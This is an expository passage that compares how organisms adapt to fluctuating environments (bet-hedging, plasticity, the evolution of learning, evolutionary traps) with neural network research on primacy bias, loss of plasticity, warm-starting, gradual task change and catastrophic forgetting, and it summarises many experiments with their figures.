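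### Evolved and trained networks with the same output

Evolution without a fixed goal can also produce neural networks that are easier to modify. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied networks from Picbreeder, a system in which people repeatedly chose images they liked and a program bred the networks that drew them. Each network turns a pixel's position into a colour. One network draws a skull, and changing a single weight smoothly opens the skull's mouth. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull, but changing that network's weights mostly distorted the picture.

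This comparison does not isolate the effect of changing goals. The Picbreeder networks also grew from smaller ones, and people chose which to keep.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference in structure affects forgetting. They illustrated this with a hand-built network that computes y = k|x|, using one weight for the slope k on both sides of zero. Training it only on positive x to reach a slightly higher slope raised the slope on both sides, and training it back restored both. Networks that had learned the function in the usual way gradually lost it on the untrained side. The hand-built network also lost its symmetry if the new slope was too far from the old one.

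When Lehman and Stanley repeatedly altered and restored part of an image, the Picbreeder networks likewise forgot much less than trained networks with the same output. New networks trained to copy the evolved networks' internal structure also forgot less, so this resistance to forgetting does not require an evolutionary history.

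## How organisms adapt to stable and variable environments

The simulated circuits received no cue about the current goal, so their populations could adapt to a change only through mutation and selection. Living organisms often do get cues, which make other kinds of adaptation possible. For example, a seedling can sense moisture in the soil, and a fly can taste a fruit before laying eggs on it.

### Specialists, generalists, plasticity and bet-hedging

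Suppose a plant species lives where some years are wet, which favors broad leaves, and others are dry, which favors deep roots. Scheiner (2014), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XIII. Interactions with developmental instability*, lists four possible results of selection in such an environment. The population may divide into specialists, some with genes for broad leaves and others with genes for deep roots. It may consist of generalists that all grow the same intermediate form. The plants may all have the same genes but grow broad leaves or deep roots depending on the moisture they sense as seedlings, which is called phenotypic plasticity. Or they may all have the same genes and each produce a random mix of broad-leaved and deep-rooted offspring, which is called bet-hedging.

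These can occur together. A population can also change genetically when conditions change, as the circuits did. One specialist becomes common during a run of wet years and the other during a run of dry ones.

### Why one bad year counts for so much

Let w be a type's fitness in a given year, meaning the number of surviving offspring that each plant leaves. If each generation lasts a year, N₀ plants become, after T years,

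N = N₀ × w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

The constant yearly fitness that would give the same total is the geometric mean of the w's, the T-th root of their product. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean), and the gap between them grows as the yearly values become more uneven.

Suppose wet and dry years alternate, and fitness is the factor by which a population multiplies each year. A wet-year specialist has a fitness of 2.0 in wet years and 0.4 in dry ones. Although its arithmetic mean fitness is 1.2, its population shrinks by 20% every two years, because 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. A generalist with a fitness of 1.1 in both kinds of year keeps growing. A dry-year specialist has a fitness of 0.4 in wet years and 2.0 in dry ones. A bet-hedging plant that produces half its offspring in each specialist form has a fitness of 1.2 every year.

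| | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1,000 plants after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-year specialist | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 328 |
| Generalist | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2,594 |
| Bet-hedger | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6,192 |

Crowding would stop real populations from growing like this, but if it affected every type equally, the ranking would stay the same.

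This ranking depends on wet and dry conditions coming in different years. If every year had both wet and dry patches, and seeds fell equally on each, the wet-year specialist would multiply by 1.2 a year and outgrow the generalist, even though the overall share of wet and dry conditions would be the same.

### When a cue is worth following

A plant that always grew the right form would have a fitness of 2.0 every year. If its cue is right in only a fraction p of years, and every seedling grows the wrong form in the others, its geometric mean fitness is 2.0ᵖ × 0.4¹⁻ᵖ. This exceeds the bet-hedger's 1.2 when p is above about 0.68. If each seedling instead has an independent chance p of being right, the mistakes average out within a year, and any p above 0.5 is enough. Sensing and responding usually use resources too, which raises both thresholds.

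Scheiner's simulations led to a similar conclusion. The genomes had some genes with a fixed effect on a trait, some whose effect depended on the environment, and some that made offspring vary at random. Over 10,000 generations, selection favoured random variation only where plasticity was a poor strategy because there was no reliable cue. Even an accurate cue can be useless if conditions change after an organism develops but before selection acts on it. When the same genes controlled both plasticity and random variation, selection for random variation sometimes produced harmful responses to the environment.

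The speed of change also matters. Kronholm (2022), in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, simulated organisms in environments with cycles lasting from one generation to 10,000. The organisms received a cue whose reliability ranged from perfect to useless. They could respond to it during their own lives or pass on a chemical record of it that influenced their offspring's early development. The inherited record evolved when the cue was reliable, the fitness penalty was small and conditions changed at an intermediate rate. It always brought a smaller benefit than responding directly, because the offspring were acting on older information.

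Models of social learning also suggest that faster change favours more recent information. According to *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals*, these models predict that organisms will rely on inherited behaviour when conditions vary little, copy others when they vary moderately, and use their own trial and error when they vary so much that copying others is unreliable.

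Genetic tracking needs slower change, because mutations take generations to arise and spread, but it may not occur even when change is slow. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* describes an experiment in which theory predicted tracking because temperature changed slowly and predictably. Instead, half the populations adapted to the extreme warm temperature and the rest to a less extreme one.

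### What experiments with bacteria and yeast found

In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) studied eight species and one additional subspecies. They kept ten populations of each at a constant 30°C and cycled another ten through 20°C, 30°C and 40°C, with two hours at each temperature. After 79 days, or about 86 generations, they measured the growth of 720 clones from these populations.

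Under alternating temperatures, the clones that had evolved in fluctuating conditions reached a higher yield, the maximum biomass a culture produces. The gain was statistically clear in only two of the nine bacteria individually, but it was clear when the researchers combined the results. At a constant 30°C, the same clones grew more slowly than those that had evolved at that temperature, and they showed no overall gain at a constant 20°C or 40°C. Tests at steady temperatures would therefore not have revealed the adaptation.

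Organisms that adapt to several conditions often perform somewhat worse in each than those that adapt to only one. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, measured this trade-off in 448 lineages of brewer's yeast. They exposed the yeast to salt or copper for 50 days, about 500 generations, at concentrations that stayed constant or alternated daily. They compared the lineages from alternating conditions with a line between two averages, one for yeast that evolved without the chemical and one for yeast that evolved at 80% of the lethal dose.

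| Performance compared with that line | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 58 of 105 (55%) | 46 of 88 (52%) |
| About equal | 30 (29%) | 34 (39%) |
| Better | 17 (16%) | 8 (9%) |

Most generalist lineages performed less well because of their breadth, but a minority did better than a compromise between the specialists, and some outperformed the average specialist in the specialists' own conditions. Because the comparison is with an average, part of this lead could come from ordinary differences among lineages.

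Lower fitness after evolving in a fluctuating environment doesn't necessarily mean that one genome can't do well in both conditions. Yeast that adapted to constant copper rarely lost fitness without it, yet some lineages that evolved in fluctuating copper still fell below the line. Fasanello and colleagues think these lineages may have adapted more slowly. The lineages spent only half their time in each condition, so 500 generations may have been too few for them to catch up.

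Fluctuating environments can also fail to produce generalists. In *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to elevated salt concentrations in pathogenic freshwater bacteria*, Ketola and Hiltunen (2014) grew *Serratia marcescens* for 133 days, roughly 300 generations. Some populations lived at a constant 0, 80 or 100 grams of salt per litre. For nine others, the concentration changed every week to a random value between 0 and 100. The researchers then measured yield at several concentrations and averaged the results.

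| History | Average yield |
|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0.70 |
| No salt | 0.55 |
| Randomly changing salt | 0.60 |
| Constant 80 g per litre | 0.71 |
| Constant 100 g per litre | 0.79 |

The bacteria from changing conditions did worse than their ancestor. Ketola and Hiltunen suggest that weekly changes were too slow, so the bacteria in effect lived through a series of stable environments, each favouring its own specialist. That can't be the whole explanation, because some yeast lineages became good generalists even though they spent about ten generations at a time in each condition, not much less than the bacteria's roughly 16. The bacteria may instead have adapted to the average concentration, about 50 grams per litre. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no treatment held constant at that level.

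### Predictable and random change

The difference may also be partly because the yeast's environment alternated regularly, while the *Serratia*'s changed in a random sequence. In *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of change by moving 24 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* between 15°C and 43°C. Periodic switching tended to produce generalists, which grew faster than their ancestor at both temperatures, while random switching tended to produce specialists, which grew faster at only one.

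The two treatments differed in their growth requirements as well as their regularity. A periodic culture moved to the next temperature only after it had grown to a set density, while a random culture moved whether it had grown or not. The periodic cultures therefore had to grow at both temperatures, and this requirement alone could have favoured generalists.

In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) raised fruit flies for 11 generations at a constant 27°C, in a regular daily cycle of eight temperatures between 21°C and 33°C, or through the same eight temperatures in an order that they reshuffled every week. The two variable treatments differed only in the order of the temperatures. Each treatment had three populations. Before some of the tests, the researchers raised the flies' descendants at 27°C for two generations to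 remove the effects of their parents' surroundings.

In those tests, flies from the regular cycle initially had a higher risk of death than flies from the constant treatment, but by the tenth generation their risk was about 23% lower, according to the fitted model. Flies from the random treatment laid about a quarter fewer eggs. When the researchers tested flies straight from their treatments, neither difference appeared, and the random treatment raised the risk of death by about 21%. The conditions that the flies and their parents had experienced had hidden the genetic changes.

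Theory suggests that a predictable cycle should favour greater plasticity. The flies' average survival and egg-laying changed, but all three groups responded similarly to a warmer or cooler test. Eleven generations may have been too few for differences in plasticity to evolve, and the original stock had lived at a constant temperature for decades, which could have reduced the genetic variation in plasticity. The random treatment was also only partly unpredictable, because each shuffled day repeated for a week.

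Evidence for bet-hedging is mixed. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, describe bacteria that evolved to produce different forms at random when experimenters kept rewarding novel forms. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports that annual killifish, which live in pools that dry out, do not develop at more varied rates where pools are less predictable, although one might expect those conditions to favour such variation.

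### When learning evolves

Learning is a form of plasticity in which the cue comes from an individual's own experience. Its benefit depends both on how much the environment changes and on how well experience predicts the right choice.

Suppose flies can lay their eggs on apples or pears, and only one of the two is good for the larvae in any generation. A fly can learn which one by tasting the fruit early in life, and it identifies the good fruit correctly 85% of the time. If apples are good in 60% of generations, a fly that learns chooses correctly more often than one born with a preference for apples. If apples are good in 95% of generations, the inborn preference is better, even though tasting is still 85% reliable. If tasting identifies the good fruit only half the time, learning has no advantage, however often the good fruit changes.

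Dunlap and Stephens tested this idea on fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). They varied both how reliable experience was and how consistently one choice was best. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that after 30 generations, whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two. Some environments selected against learning.

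In a second experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied the reliability of smells and colours independently for 40 generations of flies. Flies whose ancestors had lived with reliable smells were better at learning about smells than about colours, and reliable colours had the opposite effect. Selection had changed which cues the flies learned from easily, so a fly from the reliable-smell lines would be slow to learn if the useful cue switched from smell to colour.

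Learning also has drawbacks. Burnham and colleagues cite an experiment in which flies that had evolved to learn better were worse at competing with other flies for survival. A slight advantage in choosing fruit might not make up for that.

### Evolutionary traps

An evolutionary trap occurs when a cue that used to lead to good choices now leads to harmful ones. For example, an insect might lay its eggs on shiny surfaces because almost everything shiny in its ancestors' world was water. Glass roofs are also shiny, but eggs laid there die. If the glass is shinier than water, the insect will prefer it and do worse than one that chooses at random.

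Herring gulls caring for their eggs follow the rule that bigger is better. Burnham and colleagues note that this rule seems to work in natural nests but can have very strange results when experimenters alter the setting. If natural eggs never grow large enough for size to be a disadvantage, selection does not favor an upper limit on the preference. Burnham and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the human taste for fat. An extra gram of fat probably helped ancestors who were often hungry, but it harms many people today.

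Young chicks follow an even simpler rule. They become attached to the first conspicuous object they meet, which in nature is usually their mother (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015, *Origins of Knowledge*). In a laboratory, it can be any object the experimenter provides.

Learning does not always help an animal avoid a trap. It may keep doing whatever brings a reward, even after the reward no longer signals anything useful. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* treats this as a failure of the learning mechanism itself, although the animal still gets its reward. A proxy goal can mislead a trained agent in much the same way.

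A variable environment prepares organisms for a misleading cue only if that cue sometimes failed there. A landscape with both ponds and shiny dry rock could prepare the imaginary insect for glass, because it would favour insects that checked for water before laying eggs. Centuries of changing temperatures would not, because shine could still be a reliable sign of water throughout.

### How far the comparison with trained networks holds

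A plastic organism changes its behaviour while its genes stay fixed, much as a network can adapt in context while its weights stay fixed. Both abilities depend on cues that were reliable in the past. *Predictability Shapes Adaptation* reports that reliable cues and frequent change favoured in-context learning in transformers. The same combination ought to favour learning in flies.

Bet-hedging has a fairly exact counterpart in prediction. With the logarithmic loss used for the coin tosses, lowering the average loss raises the geometric mean of the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers. A network that can't predict whether a toss will be heads or tails therefore gets the lowest average loss by giving both some probability, just as the plant does best by producing both kinds of offspring.

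Training that averages rewards has no counterpart to the generalist's advantage. It would favor the wet-year specialist, whose results average 1.2, over the generalist, whose results average 1.1. A population's growth multiplies from year to year, so a single year of zero fitness ends the lineage, however good the other years were. A training batch with a very high loss may damage a network, but training can continue.

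Harsh conditions can slow adaptation even if a population survives, because fewer individuals produce fewer new mutations. This effect was too weak to matter in the *Serratia* experiment, where populations at 100 grams of salt per litre had much less biomass than those at 80 grams but became just as salt-tolerant. Neural networks have no equivalent problem, since a high loss does not reduce the number of weights that training can adjust.

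Populations also keep genetic variation. A gene that helps in dry years can survive in a few plants through a run of wet ones and spread again later. An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights, so if an update overwrites an ability, the ability survives only if the developer saved an earlier copy. Vinton and colleagues started with flies from a large, varied population, which helps explain how the flies could change within 11 generations. The *Serratia* populations each descended from a single colony and depended mainly on new mutations.

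Evolution and network training differ most in how improvements arise. In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a population as climbing the steepest slope of a landscape whose height is fitness. Gradient descent resembles this climb in reverse, except that it calculates the slope and nothing in a population does. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, selection can act only on variants that already exist, and chance and migration also move the population. Because gradient descent calculates the slope, a network may need only a few updates to follow a change when a population would need many generations for the right mutation to arise. The speeds of change that favour plasticity or bet-hedging in organisms therefore give no direct estimate of the speeds that would favour similar strategies in networks.

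## How early training data leaves a lasting mark

Igl and colleagues found that when the data change during training, the early data keep some influence even after long training on the new data.

In one experiment, researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the training set. For the first 1,000 epochs, they used four versions of the data. The first version was the complete set of photographs with correct labels. The second began with a small fraction of the photographs, and the researchers added more after each epoch. The third began with a wrong label on every photograph, and they corrected a fixed number after each epoch. The fourth was like the third, except that they drew new wrong labels at random in every epoch. For the last 1,500 epochs, every network trained on the complete, correctly labeled set.

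| First 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct data | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels that kept changing | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few photographs at first | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so a developer watching only the training error would not have noticed a problem. Test accuracy had levelled off well before the end, so more training would probably not have helped. The version of the training data that never contained a wrong label did the most harm. That version changed during training and lacked variety early on, and 1,500 later epochs on the full variety did not make up for it.

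### Early features that stay in use

Igl and colleagues attribute the result to what they call legacy features. A feature is an aspect of the input that a network has learned to respond to. For example, a network trained first on a few hundred photographs might learn that a certain shade of blue means an aeroplane. When the rest of the photographs arrive, this rule is still right often enough to be useful, so training keeps it and adds other features to handle the exceptions. The network ends up with many narrow rules that together fit every training photograph but work less well on new ones.

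If this is right, early features should do lasting harm only when they are partly useful, because training would replace useless ones and good ones would do no damage. To test this, Igl and colleagues trained networks for 700 epochs on altered data and then for 800 on the complete, correct data, varying how much of the early data they altered. To measure how useful the early features were, they froze every layer except the last after the first stage, retrained that layer on the correct data and measured test accuracy. Features that supported an accuracy of only about 30% hardly affected the finished network, while features that supported about 60% markedly lowered its accuracy. Networks with such partly useful early features also ended up relying on more features, as the hypothesis predicts.

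A damaged network still makes good predictions on its training data, so a new network can learn from them. Igl and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the damaged networks' predictions on the training photographs, without using the true labels. This technique, called distillation, brought test accuracy back to the level of ordinary training.

A developer with labelled photographs could train a new network on the labels, but agents have no such labels. Most reinforcement learning methods also need data from something close to the agent's current policy, so retraining an agent from scratch is harder. Igl and colleagues therefore trained a new network to imitate the agent's current one, a technique called distillation, and replaced the old network with the new one. They repeated this during training. On average across six video games, this raised scores on levels the agents had not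 trained on. In one game, *Climber*, it did so without raising scores on the training levels. But distillation can improve accuracy even when the training data never changed, so the gains do not measure only the harm from changing data.

### Starting from yesterday's weights

A company that receives new data every day might update its model by continuing from yesterday's weights, a practice called warm-starting. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training networks on a random half of an image collection and then on all of it. They compared these networks with ones trained on the whole collection from random weights. Both halves came from the same distribution, so only the amount of data changed.

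On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 51.7% test accuracy after a warm start and 56.2% from random weights. Both figures are low for this dataset, partly because the researchers used a small learning rate and did not add altered copies of the photographs. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the size of each weight's updates, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. A warm start lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss has no poor local minima, by less than one percentage point.

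Even a few epochs of training on half the data hurt generalisation. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between warm-started and new networks widened as the dataset grew. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but only when training largely erased the warm start. Those networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights.

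Ash and Adams found a remedy that takes less computation, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. In a simple network, shrinking the weights makes the predictions less confident but leaves the top-scoring answer unchanged. It also evens out the gradients, which in a warm-started network are much larger for new images than for old ones. Networks treated this way generalised about as well as networks trained from scratch, and they trained faster.

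### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

The networks in these experiments could fit the new data but generalised poorly from it. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) call this primacy bias and distinguish it from loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to reduce its training loss. Many papers use "loss of plasticity" for both, although a developer can detect only the second from the training error.

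In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed how severe the decline can become over many tasks. They paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on 1,200 images of one pair for 250 epochs, then tested it on 200 others before moving to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did at best slightly better than a linear classifier. Test scores alone do not show how much of the decline came from failing to fit the training images and how much from failing to generalise.

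In another of their experiments, a network started with five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar image collection, and received five more at a time while continuing to train on all the earlier data. At first, it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Performance may have collapsed even in this fixed environment because the robot's changing behaviour kept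 altering its training data.

### What changes inside the network

Networks start with small random weights, so their units, the elements that combine inputs into an output, initially respond to different things. *Slow Learning with Backprop on Nonstationary Tasks*, an early manuscript, describes how small networks lost this advantage over 4,000 successive tasks. After a few hundred tasks, networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative, did worse than networks whose first layer had kept its random starting weights. All their ReLU units were outputting zero for every input. The gradient through such a unit is also zero, so gradient descent cannot make it active again. Networks with SoftSign units, whose response never becomes completely flat, lost much less.

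In larger networks, only some of the units die. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a set of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently each time. Up to a quarter of the units died, the networks' internal representations became more redundant, and their weights grew larger on average.

Large weights can slow learning because the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the weights. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that feed into such a layer by a constant then leaves the output unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Lyle and colleagues describe how fast training can change that direction by an effective learning rate:

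plain gradient descent: η / ‖w‖²

Adam and similar methods: η / ‖w‖

Here η is the ordinary learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Growing weights slow plain gradient descent because a step of a given size turns a longer vector less, and because the gradient is smaller. Adam removes the second effect by rescaling its steps to a roughly standard size.

Suppose a layer has two weights, (1, 0), the gradient is (0, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of gradient descent moves the weights to (1, −0.1), turning them by 5.7 degrees. If the weights had grown to (5, 0), the gradient would be (0, 0.2) and the step would move them to (5, −0.02), a turn of only 0.23 degrees. An Adam step would still be about 0.1 long and would turn the weights by 1.1 degrees. Making the weight vector five times as long therefore cuts the effective learning rate by a factor of 25 for gradient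 descent and five for Adam.

This growth can happen even when the data don't change. In such a layer, the gradient is at right angles to the weights, so each step of plain gradient descent makes them slightly longer. The first step in the example increased their length from 1 to 1.005. A gradual slowdown can help training settle while the data stay the same, but it hinders the network when it has to learn something new.

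L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, kept networks learning through at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. Continual backpropagation, developed by Dohare and colleagues, replaces the units that contribute least to the next layer. Each replacement starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it does not immediately alter the network's output. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, replacing about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 eliminated the loss of plasticity.

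No single mechanism explains all the results. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss on shuffled digits worse. But networks trained with and without it had about the same number of dead units, weight size and redundancy. Igl and colleagues' networks recovered from almost useless early training, which would be hard to explain if dead units had caused the harm in their experiments.

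### Raising the learning rate again

Lyle and colleagues connect primacy bias with grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later. They argue that in both cases the network fits the data using poor features that it then has to replace. These features come from the random starting weights in grokking and from earlier training in primacy bias. Methods that speed up grokking should therefore also help a network overcome the effects of its early data.

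Researchers first trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117. The networks trained on 20% of the possible pairs and usually memorised them within about 1,000 steps. When the researchers repeatedly rescaled the weights to their original length and used a high enough learning rate, the networks also learned to answer the other pairs, quickly and consistently. Even after several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 still led the networks to generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

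A high effective learning rate did not always make networks generalise. After the researchers added normalization layers, networks with rescaled weights still failed because the signals reaching their attention heads were too large. They generalised once training also shrank the normalization layers' scaling factors. A high rate lets a network change its features, but the new features may be no better than the old ones.

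Lyle and colleagues then applied the method to warm-starting. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on the full dataset for another 70. When they kept the length of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, the networks reached the same test accuracy regardless of how much of the data they had started with. Raising the learning rate alone worked less well. The second stage was as long as the first, so the experiment does not show that a warm start saves time.

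The increase has to be temporary because a network needs a low learning rate for fine adjustments. In reinforcement learning, the increase can also make training unstable. Lyle and colleagues tested repeated increases with agents that played Atari games. When agents made few updates for each step of experience, the increases did about as well as a single gradual decline, so the time spent at each rate may have been what helped. With more frequent updates, repeated increases improved results in some games but made training unstable in others. Raising the rate ten times early in training and then keeping it constant gave more consistent gains.

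### Abrupt and gradual change

Many experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly, from one training step to the next. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested how much of the measured loss of plasticity comes from this abruptness. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for 5,120 images of digits, and each new task assigned new random labels. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks, which means it had lost the ability to fit new data.

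To make the change gradual, Liu and Mou blended the labels in 50 steps. Suppose an image's label changes from 3 to 7. A quarter of the way through, its target gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.55 and every other digit 0.05. Halfway through, all ten digits have a probability of 0.1. The probability of 7 then rises to 1. When tasks had no matching inputs to blend, they gradually replaced old training examples with new ones.

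In tests that varied the number of blending steps, abrupt switches caused a large drop in accuracy after 20 tasks. Two steps reduced the drop, and 50 kept accuracy nearly perfect. A small text model that learned a series of letter ciphers followed the same pattern, and abrupt switches caused a large drop after 12 tasks. Blending did not remove the problem entirely. In the main comparison on random labels, a slight loss still appeared after the 35th task. On images with shuffled pixels, abrupt switches lowered test accuracy by only about 10% over 100 tasks, so blending had less to prevent.

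Liu and Mou explain the benefit of changing the training data gradually by picturing the loss as a landscape, with the trained weights at the bottom of a valley. An abrupt switch replaces the landscape and may leave the weights near a poor valley that gradient descent cannot escape. A small change shifts the valley only slightly, so the weights stay inside it and can move to the new lowest point.

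They prove that this works if the landscape is smooth, the valley is bowl-shaped and each small change has the form

new loss(w) = old loss(Ww)

where W is a matrix that barely alters the weights. If the old minimum was at w\*, the new one is at W⁻¹w\*, close by. The loss there is also exactly the same as before. The proof therefore assumes that each new task has an equally good solution near the old one, which nothing guarantees for new random labels.

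The halfway point, where every image has the same target, can't be the main reason for the image results. It could help the network unlearn its old answers, but the two-step version also passed through that point and still lost plasticity. Replacing examples bit by bit, which has no such point, also worked for the text model.

Gradual change does not always prevent harm. Igl and colleagues altered their data slowly over 1,000 epochs, yet the networks still generalised worse. Staying in the same valley may have contributed, because training is less likely to replace half-useful features that keep working at every small step. Dohare and colleagues also tested a regression problem in which one slowly changing input flipped at a time. Errors still rose over 3 million examples, and with ReLU units they reached the level of a linear model. However, the learning network had only five hidden units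 and had to imitate a network with 100.

How often tasks change is separate from how abruptly they change. Dohare and colleagues switched the pixel order every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million examples, and performance fell over successive tasks in every case. In the regression experiments with transformers, faster change had favoured learning a general rule, but random labels have no general rule to learn.

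### Evidence from language models

The networks in most of these studies were small and trained on images or artificial tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) studied transformers that learned from ordinary text in eight languages. The models trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of one language, then 5 billion of the next, and repeated the cycle for up to 48 rounds. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

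Training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier for most models to learn, but eventually all eight began to learn it less efficiently. Not counting token embeddings, the smallest model had 5 million parameters and the largest had 314 million. The decline began after six blocks of 5 billion tokens in the smallest model and after 118 in the largest. The effects were small compared with those in the image experiments. At its best, the largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese was more than 1.5% below its value after the first cycle, and for a model with 53 million parameters the improvement was 0.5%.

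Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of blocks T before the decline began in a model with P parameters:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens it can train on before the decline by about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The formula is based on eight models, some of which fit it poorly, and both predictions are for models much larger than any of the eight.

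The three smallest models also declined when they trained on a fixed mixture of the eight languages. The model with 27 million parameters fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages one at a time. Abrupt changes may have sped up the decline, but they were not necessary for it. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first Vietnamese test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other.

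None of the suspected mechanisms matched the decline in every model. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for about 12 cycles after the decline began. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of nearly inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but performance kept getting worse.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a larger model, OLMo-1B. A version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, after both were further trained to follow instructions. The paper attributes this to weights becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that any later change does more damage. A shrinking effective learning rate would have nearly the opposite effect, because updates would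 change the model too little. A lower score after further training can also mean that the model lost earlier abilities, so this result is weaker evidence of lost plasticity than the Vietnamese tests.

Stronger weight decay may make models more adaptable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Han and colleagues that it did so for language models, even though it raised their pretraining loss. Choosing the weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss could therefore produce a model that is harder to adapt.

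## What later training overwrites and what it keeps

Besides reducing a network's plasticity, training on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. A model with a single weight is enough to show how.

### One weight and two tasks

Suppose the model always outputs its weight, w. The correct output is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Training on the first task brings w to 1. Training on the second then moves it to −1, where the loss on the first task is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so w is 0.02 after three steps and −0.79 after ten. Training on the second task overwrites the first because the second task's loss does not depend on how well the model does on the first.

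If every batch contains both tasks in equal shares, the average loss is w² + 1. This is lowest at w = 0, a compromise with a loss of 1 on each task.

Suppose the model also receives a cue c, which is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, and has a second weight v, so that its output is w + vc. With w = 0 and v = 1, its behaviour is conditional on the cue, and both losses are zero. Large networks have many weights, and their input often contains some cue, so their tasks rarely conflict as completely as these two do without one.

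### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is to keep training on some of the old data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on one kind of text at a time, such as emails or maths problems. They mixed in up to 5% pretraining data and measured forgetting by the rise in the loss on pretraining text. As a rule of thumb, they found that 1% was enough to prevent forgetting, with little effect on how well the models learned the new text. They fitted the formula

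rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data. The other constants depend on the kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect as making the model larger. For maths problems, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay divides the first term by about 28. For Wikipedia, the fitted values give a factor of only about 2, but Wikipedia is closer to the pretraining text, so there is less forgetting to prevent.

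In the one-weight example, 1% replay would barely help. The best weight would be −0.98, and the loss on the first task would still be 3.92. A little replay works only if the network can do both tasks at once. Bethune and colleagues likewise suggest that large models can learn a new task while keeping most of what they know, but small ones have to divide their capacity between the two.

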